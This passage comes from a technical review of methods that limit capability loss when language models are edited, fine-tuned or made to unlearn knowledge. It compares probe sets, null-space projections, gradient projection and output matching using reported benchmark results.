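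All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Kwon and colleagues say that models above 70 billion need separate study. The experiments also made many edits. After 100 single AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3's GSM8K score was 87.5 with either Wikipedia or generated text, less than a point below the unedited model. After 1,000, it was 82.1 with Wikipedia and 85.6 with generated text. A developer who corrects a few hundred facts in a model like Qwen3 would probably see little difference on these benchmarks with either sample.

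## Experiments in fine-tuning

Knowledge editing is a hard test for probe sets because it packs thousands of unrelated facts into a few matrices. Fine-tuning for a single new task is usually gentler, and probe sets have produced their most impressive results there. In some experiments from 2025 and 2026, ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated an ability, while adding a constraint computed from a few hundred examples kept it nearly intact. However, most of the tests covered the same ability as the probes.

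### Testing the ability that supplied the probes

Zhou and Xie tested their method, Fora, on Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. They first trained the model on 5,000 examples of either English–Chinese translation or school mathematics, so that it had a definite ability to lose, and then fine-tuned it on something else. They ran 500 to 1,000 inputs for the first ability through the model and took the 16 strongest directions of the activations entering each layer as the columns of a matrix $Q$. The main part of the weight change is

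$$P_U\,M\,(I-QQ^\top),$$

where training can change $M$ freely. The factor on the right keeps $M$ from acting on the directions in $Q$, and $P_U$ stops the change from affecting the 100 strongest output directions of the original weights.

The table shows averages over five runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. In the COGS task, a model turns English sentences into logical formulas.

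| Ability to keep | New task | Before | Full fine-tuning | Fora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, perplexity | COGS | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.39 |
| Translation, perplexity | GSM8K | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.35 |
| GSM8K, per cent correct | Translation | 49.7 | 47.4 | 48.8 |

Fora barely reduced performance on the new tasks. Replacing $Q$ with the strongest input directions of the weight matrix itself gave a perplexity of 4.86 after COGS training, worse than with no constraint, so the choice of directions mattered. But the losses were small to begin with, and Zhou and Xie did not test a third ability, so a model that kept its translation skills while learning COGS may have lost some of its mathematical ability undetected.

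The tests of LoRA-Null have the same limitation, since Tang and colleagues used factual questions both as probes and as tests. Their experiments with instruction-following data also show that the measure is unreliable. Ordinary LoRA training on this data raised Llama 3's score on WebQuestions, a third set of factual questions, from 13.7 to 20.5. The model probably learned few of those facts from the data and instead changed the form of its answers, which exact-match scoring also rewards. Some of what LoRA-Null protects may therefore also be the form of the answers.

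The effect on safety behaviour is larger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K problems, with unsafe examples making up a tenth of the data. Ordinary LoRA raised the share of harmful answers to unseen malicious prompts from 2.4 to 56.0 per cent. With their method, GuardSpace, the share was 3.6 per cent, and the model solved 28.0 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 23.8 per cent under ordinary LoRA.

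GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the original model and computes the covariance $C$ of the activations. For each weight matrix $W$, it decomposes the product $WC$, freezes the components that contribute most to the layer's response to these prompts, and trains only the 128 weakest. It then multiplies the trained part by a null-space projector, also built from $C$, as AlphaEdit does. The projector provides nearly all the protection. The harmful share was 52.0 per cent without the projector, compared with 5.2 per cent when only the decomposition was removed.

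The large gap between LoRA and GuardSpace depends on having unsafe examples in the training data. When the data contained only mathematics, the share of harmful responses was 8.8 per cent with LoRA and 2.8 per cent with GuardSpace. GuardSpace also needed more than 220 probe prompts to bring the share down to between 4 and 6 per cent. With a projector built from 120 prompts, the share was 24.8 per cent.

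GuardSpace's protection extends to new prompts from other collections, but these are still harmful requests. A model that refused too much would also get a good harmfulness score, and the accuracy on GSM8K rules out only the most extreme case, in which the model refuses even math problems. Refusals may also be unusually easy to protect, because the first few words usually determine whether the model will refuse. Probes without answers might therefore be enough to protect refusals, though they would not be enough for a long calculation.

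### From one kind of mathematics to another

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, a different team from AlphaEdit's, recorded activations from whole solutions. They started with Qwen2.5 3B after reinforcement learning on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had the model write out solutions to some of them. For each layer, they set aside the directions that account for 99 per cent of the activations' squared strength and made the remaining directions the columns of a matrix $N$. The weight change is then

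$$\Delta W=BCN^\top,$$

with $N$ fixed and $B$ and $C$ trainable. Whatever values $B$ and $C$ take, the change can respond only to the 1 per cent that $N$ leaves open. On average, between 29 and 45 per cent of a layer's directions remain available for the new task, depending on the matrix.

Eight of the new tasks were sets of multiple-choice common-sense and science questions with short answers. Averaged over these eight, the MATH score fell from 63.8 to 8.3 after ordinary LoRA but only to 63.4 after Null-Basis LoRA, which learned the new tasks equally well. After ordinary LoRA on a ninth task, using software tools, the model still scored 58.2 on MATH. Much of the drop after training on the other eight presumably occurred because the model began giving short answers to MATH problems instead of working through them.

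The next table gives scores on other benchmarks. It probably describes the run on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, because the MATH scores match that run's. "Replay" means ordinary LoRA with a small number of MATH solutions mixed into the training data.

| Test | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Replay | Null-Basis LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.8 | 8.9 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| MATH-500 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
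| AGIEval, mathematics | 62.0 | 5.1 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 84.3 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.9 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 63.6 |

Replay and Null-Basis LoRA both took their reference data from MATH and both preserved the model's score on it, so a test on competition problems alone would have shown little difference between them. But with replay the model lost a third of its GSM8K score, and replay prevented less than half of the loss that ordinary LoRA caused on MMLU. The same kind of reference data can therefore protect very different amounts of the model, depending on how a method uses it. Replay requires only that the model keep producing good solutions to the replayed problems. Null-Basis LoRA also preserves the internal steps the model uses to solve the reference problems, and the model apparently uses many of the same steps for school mathematics and science.

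Results from a second model support this. Qwen2.5 1.5B, with probes from GSM8K, kept its full scores on MATH and on the MMLU science questions. None of the five benchmarks tests code, translation or general knowledge, so these results don't show whether protection extends beyond mathematics and science.

The method needed few examples. Retention was stable with 64 to 512 problems and fell mainly at 32. It was also stable when Fang and colleagues protected only the directions carrying 80 per cent of the squared strength, but dropped sharply at 75 per cent. They also compared their method with LoRA-Null's looser version, which starts from the weakest directions and then lets training change them. Starting there was evidently not enough to preserve capabilities. The looser version averaged 55.0 on MATH over all nine tasks, against 63.2 for Null-Basis LoRA, and scored only 3.4 on GSM8K in the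 ARC-Challenge run.

### Removing reference gradients

An activation constraint blocks changes to a layer's output even when the model's predictions hardly depend on them. A constraint on the loss avoids this. Let $L$ be the loss on the reference data, $g$ its gradient, and $H$ its *Hessian*, the matrix that records how the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a parameter change $\Delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

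$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

If $\Delta$ is small, the last term is much smaller than the one before it. An update at right angles to $g$ therefore leaves the reference loss almost unchanged.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied gradient projection to safety training, which often makes models less useful in other ways. They used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones as reference data. They computed the average gradient for each set, then subtracted from every safety gradient its component in the plane spanned by the two averages.

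The argument holds for a single small step. Over many steps, the parameters move far enough to change the direction of the reference gradients, so the method has to recompute them. Sun and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.33 per cent before safety training and 1.57 after unprotected training. It scored 3.35 when they recomputed the reference gradients every five steps, but 1.50 when they computed them only once, which was no better than unprotected training.

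Averaging weakens the guarantee further. When two examples have gradients that point in opposite directions, the gradients cancel in the average, and an update can make one answer worse and the other better without changing the average loss.

Sun and colleagues also varied the reference data, which gives the most direct test of whether one kind of probe protects another ability. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. HHH tests judgments about which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

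| Reference data | SimpleQA | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.33 | 64.3 | 88.8 |
| None | 1.57 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Helpful answers | 1.94 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Truthful answers | 3.17 | 61.7 | 87.5 |
| Both, as separate gradients | 3.35 | 63.4 | 90.7 |

Freezing helpful answers restored the HHH score but recovered only a fifth of the loss on SimpleQA. Freezing truthful answers recovered nine tenths of the SimpleQA loss but none of the loss on HHH. With either set alone, IFEval scores were lower than with no protection. The differences on HHH and IFEval are only a point or two and could be chance, but the SimpleQA pattern is clear. With this method, probes mainly protect abilities similar to the ones they test.

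Longer safety training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation, did more damage. Qwen2.5's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 without protection, but only to 64.0 with it. But on MMLU, the protected model scored 70.6, below both the unprotected model's 72.1 and the original 73.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, protection reduced the loss from 3.2 points to 2.9.

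In this setting, mixing in 10,000 general examples, a form of replay, preserved less of the model's ability to follow instructions than gradient projection did, and it also weakened the safety training. The model trained with replay scored 56.9 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Its score for resisting attempts to get around its safety training was 73.2, compared with 97.1 with gradient projection.

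### Moving where the loss is flat

At a minimum of the reference loss, $g$ is zero and removing it from an update does nothing. The damage then depends on the curvature term. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, restrict training to directions in which that term is close to zero. Developers rarely train a language model all the way to a minimum, so Ikram and colleagues measure change with a *Bregman divergence*, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss. For small updates it is approximately

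$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_{\text{out}}J\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the model's outputs and $H_{\text{out}}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. With the usual loss for next-token prediction, this divergence is the same as the KL divergence from the original model. CrispEdit therefore limits training to directions in which a KL penalty on the probe set would hardly rise.

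The matrix $G$ is far too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it separately for each layer from two smaller covariances. One is the covariance of the activations entering the layer. The other is computed from gradients at the layer's output and measures how strongly the predictions depend on each output direction. A weight change that responds to input direction $j$ and alters output direction $i$ has a curvature of roughly $\lambda^{\text{in}}_j\lambda^{\text{out}}_i$, the product of the two eigenvalues, and CrispEdit blocks the changes for which this product is largest. AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL use only $\lambda^{\text{in}}_j$, so they also block changes that would barely affect any prediction. Kwon and colleagues prove that output sensitivity does not affect the exact edit with the smallest penalty, but their proof does not apply to CrispEdit, which runs many restricted training steps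 instead.

Ikram and colleagues used CrispEdit to fine-tune facts into Llama 3 8B, with Wikipedia text as the probe set. The table shows results for 3,000 CounterFact edits. Another language model judged the edited model's answers about the new facts.

| Method | New facts | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning, no constraint | 12.3 | 67.4 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
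| Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 68.6 | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 61.1 | 69.4 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 76.5 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning reduced the MMLU score by two points and the GSM8K score by 55, so a model can lose most of its GSM8K score while its MMLU score barely changes.

CrispEdit kept both, along with the ability to follow instructions, although Wikipedia contains few worked calculations and hardly any instructions. Each test used 200 examples, so a difference of about three points could be due to chance, but CrispEdit's lead over unconstrained fine-tuning was far larger. Results were similar for two other collections of facts. This is the best evidence so far that a probe set can protect abilities it does not cover.

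However, fine-tuning a single layer with no probe set preserved these abilities almost as well, though the model learned fewer of the new facts. Good scores on unsampled abilities therefore need not come from the probes. Comparing CrispEdit with and without its projection isolates the probes' contribution. On 3,000 edits from ZsRE, removing the projection badly damaged the model's other abilities, but with the projection, 100 Wikipedia samples were enough to preserve them strongly.

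A version for edits that arrive in batches used only 30 samples on CounterFact, and the model still scored 73.0 on GSM8K and 68.5 on IFEval. This version also adds statistics from earlier edits, so the scores can't be attributed to the 30 samples alone. The result still supports the argument that protecting a few shared directions can be enough to preserve capabilities.

### Matching outputs and replaying examples

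Zhou and Xie also ran Learning without Forgetting, which matches the original model's outputs on the *new* task's inputs, so their tests show how well it preserves an ability that those inputs don't sample. Matching outputs on COGS sentences kept the translation perplexity at 4.39, as good as Fora's result with translation inputs as probes, but the model scored 92.1 per cent on COGS instead of 99.0. When the new task was translation, matching outputs on translation inputs reduced the drop on GSM8K from 2.3 points to 1.4, but the model learned translation less well.

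Some of this protection may come from learning less, so retention scores are hard to interpret without scores on the new task. Fang and colleagues also tested self-distillation, which gives the model demonstrations of the new task, has it write its own answers, and trains it on those answers, without any mathematics examples. On Qwen2.5 3B, this method kept the MATH score at 63.2 but averaged only 69.8 on the new tasks, compared with 84.7 for ordinary LoRA. On the 1.5B model, it fully preserved mathematics but scored 11.9 on the new tasks.

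The *Selective Generalization* experiments also support output matching. A KL penalty on alignment data (examples of the behaviour the developers wanted to keep) beat more elaborate methods.

Direct comparisons between output matching and replay are harder to find. Zhou and Xie tried both, but under different conditions, and used replay only in LoRA training. In those LoRA runs, translation perplexity after COGS training was 4.54 without protection, 4.50 with 1 per cent of translation examples mixed in, and 4.55 with 10 per cent. A low-rank version of Fora reached 4.38. Replay looks weak in all three studies that tried it, but none used it as the main method. Choosing the examples and proportions more carefully might improve it.

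### Sampled and tested abilities

The table lists what each study sampled and what it tested. The last column gives the share of the drop in scores under unprotected training that the method prevented. These shares are calculated from the scores above and from Tang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 after mathematics training. They are not comparable across rows because the drops ranged from very small to very large.

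| Study | Sampled | Tested | Inside or outside the sampled kind | Loss prevented, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, LoRA-Null | factual questions | factual questions | inside | 49 to 77 |
| Zhou and Xie, Fora | translation or school mathematics | the same ability | inside | 62 to 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GuardSpace | harmful prompts | other harmful prompts | inside | 98 |
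| Sun and colleagues | helpful or truthful answers | the matching test | inside | 91 to 98 |
| Fang and colleagues, Null-Basis LoRA | competition mathematics | school mathematics | borderline | 100 |
| Fang and colleagues, Null-Basis LoRA | competition mathematics | science questions | mostly outside | 90 |
| Ikram and colleagues, CrispEdit | Wikipedia text | school mathematics, following instructions | outside | 96 to 100 |
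| Zhou and Xie, output matching | the new task's inputs | translation or school mathematics | outside | 37 to 100 |
| Sun and colleagues | helpful or truthful answers | the other set's test | outside | 2 to 21 |

For capabilities of the kind the probes sampled, every method prevented about half of the loss or more, and usually most of it. For other capabilities, the share prevented ranged from almost none to all. Only CrispEdit and Null-Basis LoRA prevented nearly all of a large loss that ordinary training caused in something the probes did not contain. The 100 per cent figure for output matching is the share prevented of a 0.05 rise in perplexity, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

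The number of directions a method protects may explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues remove two directions from the whole model's update, one for each reference set, and the protection hardly extends beyond those sets. Null-Basis LoRA blocks hundreds or thousands of directions in each layer, including many that serve other abilities. Fora blocks only 16 per layer, so testing it on a third ability would help show whether this explanation is right.

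The abilities these experiments tested outside the probe set are among the most common ones. School mathematics, science questions and simple instructions all appear often in training data and probably share many directions with ordinary prose. None of the studies deliberately tested whether a rare skill, or one that uses directions the probes lacked, survived fine-tuning.

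## Experiments in unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, whereas editing and fine-tuning are meant to add something and cause losses only as a side effect. The developer has to confine the loss to the targeted knowledge, which is hard because dangerous or private knowledge usually shares vocabulary and background facts with harmless knowledge. For example, a model that has lost hazardous virology knowledge should still be able to explain how a flu vaccine works. Unlearning researchers have also looked hardest for damage outside the probe set, in one case by training a second model to find questions that the altered model could no longer answer.

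### The forget set and the probe set

The unlearning method RMU acts on the activations at one chosen layer. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the altered model's activation for a token $t$, and $h_{\theta_0}(t)$ the original model's. RMU draws a random direction $u$, fixes a length $c$, and trains the weights of a few layers to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\in F}\,\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in D}\,\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\|^2.$$

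Here $F$ is the forget set, $D$ is the probe set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term drives activations on the forget set towards one meaningless vector, which later layers can't turn into a sensible continuation. The second term keeps activations on the probe set at their original values.

Neither loss term covers texts outside both sets, such as a question about vaccines. Training only has to find a feature that separates the two sets. If the probe set is general encyclopaedic text, "about viruses" may separate them as well as "about dangerous uses of viruses", and a model that reacts to the broader feature then gets the same training loss.

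The KL-based method from *TOFU* constrains the model's outputs on the probe set rather than its activations. It can raise the loss on the forget set without limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop training, and the damage to the model's capabilities depends heavily on that decision.

### Harmless questions close to the forget set

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for *knowledge holes*. These are harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answers. They tested RMU, the KL-based method (which they call GAKL), and two methods that keep training on retained examples, NPOGD and LLMU. NPOGD treats the forget set as rejected answers in preference training. LLMU raises the loss on the forget set and trains the model to give irrelevant replies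 to forget-set prompts.

For RMU, they used a version of Zephyr 7B that RMU's developers had released. The forget set came from biology papers and the retained data from Wikipedia. They applied the other three methods to Mistral 7B, with 50 harmful exchanges to forget and a probe set of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They stopped training these models once no answer to the forget-set prompts was harmful.

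A language model then picked keywords from the forget texts and wrote a harmless question about each. One example in its instructions uses the keyword "pipe" for a question about plumbing. A filter removed malformed questions and any answerable from a forget text, leaving 105 of 1,000 questions for RMU and 161 of 200 for the other methods. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10, with 1 typically given to incomplete answers or gibberish.

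The table shows the results before and after unlearning. MT-Bench is a general test of open-ended answers, also scored on a ten-point scale. The "searched" questions come from a separate search for failures, described below.

| Method | Keyword questions, mean score | Keyword questions rated 1, per cent | Searched questions rated 1, per cent | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5 | 89.4 | .535 → .512 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
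| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2 | 89.4 | .535 → .516 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7 | 82.3 | .535 → .536 | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7 | 98.7 | .585 → .574 | 7.3 → 7.0 |

RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about one percentage point, but the answers to 48 of the 105 keyword questions got the lowest possible rating, which none had received before. Nobody chose these questions because they failed, so 45.7 per cent is a fair estimate of how often RMU ruins answers to questions of this kind, give or take about ten percentage points for chance. If no answer had failed, the $3/n$ bound would have put the rate below about 3 per cent. The estimate covers only harmless questions about terms in the forget texts, not questions about unrelated subjects such as cooking or history.

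The figure may also be somewhat too high. The filter seems to have compared each question with only the 200 passages that supplied the keywords. RMU's developers may have trained on other passages from the same collection, and some of those could contain the answers to questions that the filter let through, in which case those questions would not count as knowledge holes.

The KL-based method had the highest local rate of the four. Its score on TruthfulQA, which supplied the probes, rose from 0.560 to 0.581, but three quarters of the keyword questions got the lowest rating. A KL penalty on 817 varied questions evidently did little to preserve answers to harmless questions close to the forget set.

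The damage from LLMU training depended heavily on when training stopped. After 600 steps, two of the 50 answers to forget-set prompts were still harmful, and one of the 161 keyword questions got the lowest rating. After 740 steps, no harmful answers remained, but 62 keyword questions got the lowest rating. Nearly all the measured damage therefore came in the last 140 steps. A developer who could accept the two remaining failures, or deal with them in some other way, could have stopped at 600 steps and had a much less damaged model.

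All of these Mistral runs trained small LoRA adapters. When Ko and colleagues instead used LLMU to update all the weights, at a much lower learning rate, about 24 per cent of keyword answers got the lowest rating. Three judge models gave similar figures. The mean score varied with a standard deviation of about two points, so a single run is a poor guide to what the method usually does.

### Questions found by searching for failures

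For the second set of questions, Ko and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. Llama started from the keyword questions and from questions on the retained material. A well-formed question that drew a gibberish answer earned the top reward of 10, with bonuses for variety. The researchers kept every question that earned a 10 at any point in training. For RMU, the filter reduced these from 1,627 to 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75.

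The unlearned model got the lowest rating on 74 of these 75 questions, which is the 98.7 per cent in the table. The original model averaged 7.7 on the same questions, so the failures are real and easy to reproduce. But the questions were in the set because the unlearned model had already failed them, so the percentage mainly measures how reliably it fails them again and can't be used to estimate how common such questions are.

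Estimating that requires at least knowing how many questions the search tried. The appendix lists 50 epochs and 128 episodes but gives no total. If each epoch consisted of 128 questions, the search tried 6,400, and about a quarter of them earned the top reward. Even an exact count wouldn't give the failure rate for ordinary users, because the question writer was learning to produce failures.

After 400 steps of the LLMU training run, no keyword question got the lowest rating, but the questions from the search already averaged 1.7 out of 10. A search like this can return very low scores for a model that rarely fails.

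Ko and colleagues search for failures in what they call "latent knowledge", meaning knowledge of topics unrelated to the forget set, not latent capabilities. For the three methods applied to Mistral, the search found failures on distant topics. After NPOGD, the model broke down when asked how to catch a butterfly, and after LLMU it gave a nonsensical answer about keeping teeth healthy. Other failures involved food, folklore and entertainment.

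For RMU, almost all of the questions concerned viruses, vaccines and related research methods, even though 800 of the starting questions came from Wikipedia topics. This suggests that failures on distant subjects were harder to find, which is modest evidence in the probe set's favour, but a question writer that easily earns rewards in virology has little incentive to try other subjects.

### Adding the failures to the probe set

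Ko and colleagues tried to fix the discovered failures by putting them into the probe set and unlearning again with LLMU. They kept the probe set at 817 questions, but 600 were now failures from the search, 100 were keyword questions and only 117 came from TruthfulQA. They then searched the new model for failures, put a selection of those into the set, and repeated the process. In every round they stopped training when no harmful answers remained.

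| Round | Keyword questions, mean score | Keyword questions rated 1, per cent | Newly found questions, mean score | Newly found questions rated 1, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.5 | 38.5 | 1.13 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.14 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 65.2 | 1.06 | 94.9 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 27.6 | 1.09 | 91.7 |

The first round greatly reduced failures on keyword questions, including those outside the probe set. Ko and colleagues report that failures on the 100 keyword questions they added fell from 39 to 12. Subtracting these counts from the totals leaves about 23 failures among the other 61 questions before the round and one after it.

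This did not last into the second round, when about 105 of the 161 keyword questions got the lowest rating. Only 61 of the 161 were outside the probe set, so at least 44 of the failures were on questions that the method was supposed to protect. Even in the first round, the number of the 600 discovered failures with the lowest rating fell only from 538 to 373. Much of the trouble was therefore leakage on the probes themselves. LLMU trains on retained examples but doesn't hold the model's responses to them fixed, and its other two objectives can outweigh that training.

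After each round, the search again found questions that the model failed. Ko and colleagues compare this to an onion, with new holes under the old ones. Three rounds were not enough to remove the failures, but it is unclear whether repairing some caused others, because nobody tested the earlier models on the newly found questions, and they might have failed those too. With one run per round and so much variation between runs, the swings on keyword questions could also be largely due to chance. The experiment did not include RMU. Repairing the finished model instead didn't work, because it undid part or most of the unlearning.

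### How damage changes with distance

A simple classifier shows why harmless inputs close to the forget set are damaged most, and why even a complete probe set may not protect them. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse logistic regression with at least as many features as examples. Their unlearning method assigns random labels to the forgotten examples and trains on these together with every retained example. The random labels average out, so with long training and vanishing weight decay, the model gives the correct score to each retained example and a score of zero to each forgotten one.

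Consider a new input $x=X_R^\top v_R+X_F^\top v_F$, a weighted sum of retained examples (the rows of $X_R$) and forgotten ones (the rows of $X_F$). The model is linear, so its score for $x$ is the same weighted sum of its scores for the examples. Let $\theta^*$ be a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. The unlearned model's score differs from the retrained model's by

$$-\langle\theta^*,\,X_F^\top v_F\rangle.$$

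Suppose the retrained model would output 4 for a retained example and 2 for a forgotten one. For an input halfway between them, it would output 3, while the unlearned model would output 2. The unlearned model's error is zero on the whole probe set but not on nearby inputs. Language models are not linear and RMU does not use random labels, so the result shows how damage can arise but does not predict how large it would be in practice. Dolgova and Stich saw the expected pattern in a small image network. After the network unlearned the digit 9 by either of two methods, its accuracy fell most on the digits whose representations were closest to those of 9.

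Language models show a similar gradient. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from 584 biology topics. They tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, including one made with RMU. All eight lost the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all recovered with distance. Gradient Difference, which trains on retained examples, was an exception and lost accuracy steeply at every distance. Earlier tests of the same eight methods on MMLU had found only minimal losses. The accuracy curves were almost the same for three other model families, so the choice of method appears to matter more than the choice of model.

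Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they measured the damage to the set itself, to other passages from its cluster, and to passages from the other nine clusters. Their main measure was the ratio of a passage's perplexity after unlearning to its perplexity before, so 1 means no change. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, but used them only on Llama 3.1 8B after gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set.

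| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Correct before, per cent | Correct after, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same subject cluster | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Gradient ascent uses no probe set, so these effects show what happens without protection. They are the largest in the study, along with those of gradient ascent on Qwen2.5 7B.

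The other two methods in the study did far less damage. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is the preference training used in NPOGD. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions with the targeted tokens' scores reduced. The order of the three layers was the same for both methods, but the perplexity ratio was only between 1.05 and 1.65 on the forget set and lower on the other two layers. Su and colleagues link the difference to gradient ascent having no term for retained data. That may be part of the reason, but NPO and UNDIAL also made the models forget much less, so there was less damage to spread. Running the same method with and without a probe set, at equal levels of forgetting, would separate the two explanations.

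After gradient ascent, perplexity on unrelated passages more than doubled, while multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than three points. Either perplexity exaggerates the loss of knowledge or multiple-choice questions miss much of it. The questions clearly missed a lot in Ko and colleagues' experiments, where a model trained with RMU answered simple questions about virology with gibberish but its MMLU score hardly changed.

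Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage before any unlearning. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget passages and the test passages. On Llama, such comparisons had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage, depending on the method. A developer could use such predictions to decide where a probe set needs more examples.

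### Closeness in wording and form

Two texts can also be close because they share a word or a layout. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, with a probe set of questions on related subjects. When they asked the model after RMU which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", it repeated "Answer" over and over. It broke down on every capitalised "Challenger" but was unaffected by "challenger" in lower case. In the training data, "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, so the word alone was enough to distinguish that set from the probe set.

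*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of damage to harmless answers that share a form with answers in the forget set. The probe set consisted of school science questions. To test for damage, the researchers took general patterns from the answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions, and asked for the same patterns on harmless topics. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model for images and text, RMU reduced the average quality of the answers to these requests from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Scores on two of three standard benchmarks hardly changed, but the third fell from 39.6 to 31.7.

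The KL-based method reduced quality to 2.85 on the same model while removing very little of the harmful behaviour. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, it did not damage the harmless answers but removed none of the harmful behaviour. SPAR, a remedy proposed by You et al., excludes patterns common to most text from the forgetting objective. It worked almost perfectly on LLaVA, with a quality score of 7.07, but failed to unlearn anything on Qwen.

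### Wider probe sets

Peleg and colleagues designed a training and test collection, SUITE, to mark the boundary of the forget set more precisely. The closest tier of retain questions covers other facts about the same subject as the forget questions, such as the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, and later tiers cover other shuttles, other accidents and more distant topics. Further questions share only a word or a sentence form with the forget questions, and some test general knowledge. Tiers 0 to 10 supply both training and test questions, while tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test.

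The table compares training on this wide collection and on a narrow one, which had only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related subjects. "Retained" is the percentage of held-out retain questions the model answered correctly. "Still known" is the percentage of target facts the model revealed under at least one form of question.

| Method | Retained, narrow | Retained, wide | Still known, narrow | Still known, wide |
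|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient Difference | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |

The wide collection improved retention for every method except NPO, which retained one point less but forgot far more of what it was meant to forget. Gradient Difference improved the most: its retention loss shrank from 27 points to six. The wide collection also contains more varied forget questions, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wider probe set. RMU's good retention means little here, because it had not removed any facts under this strict test.

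With the narrow collection, matching the original model's outputs also preserved more than training on retained text. JensUn and JensUn++, the method that Peleg and colleagues propose, match the original model's probabilities using a symmetric relative of KL divergence, and they retained 46 to 47 per cent. Gradient Difference, NPO and PDU train on the correct answers, and they retained between 24 and 41 per cent. The wide collection closed much of the gap for Gradient Difference and PDU, so output matching seems to matter most when the probe set is poor.

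In a harder test, the same Llama model had to forget four topics one after another, with the wide collection as training data. All five methods kept MMLU within a point of its original 58.0. On the closest tier, the score fell from 44.0 to 38.7 with JensUn++, 30.7 with PDU and 17.3 with Gradient Difference. The nearest knowledge was therefore the hardest to keep, even with examples from that tier in the probe set, and the MMLU scores did not reflect the loss.

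The untrained tiers, 11 to 15, did better. Their score fell from 57.2 to 56.4 with PDU and to 54.6 with JensUn++, though it fell to 45.4 with NPO. PDU and JensUn++ largely preserved performance on topics that the probe set did not contain. But these topics are also further from the forget set, where damage is usually smaller, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the preservation came from the probe set and how much from that distance.

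### Probes chosen near the forget set

If damage concentrates near the forget set, a developer can also move the probes closer without collecting more. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, rank all retained examples by the distance of their representations from the forget set. An example with rank $r$ then gets the sampling weight

$$w=1+\beta\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{m}\right),$$

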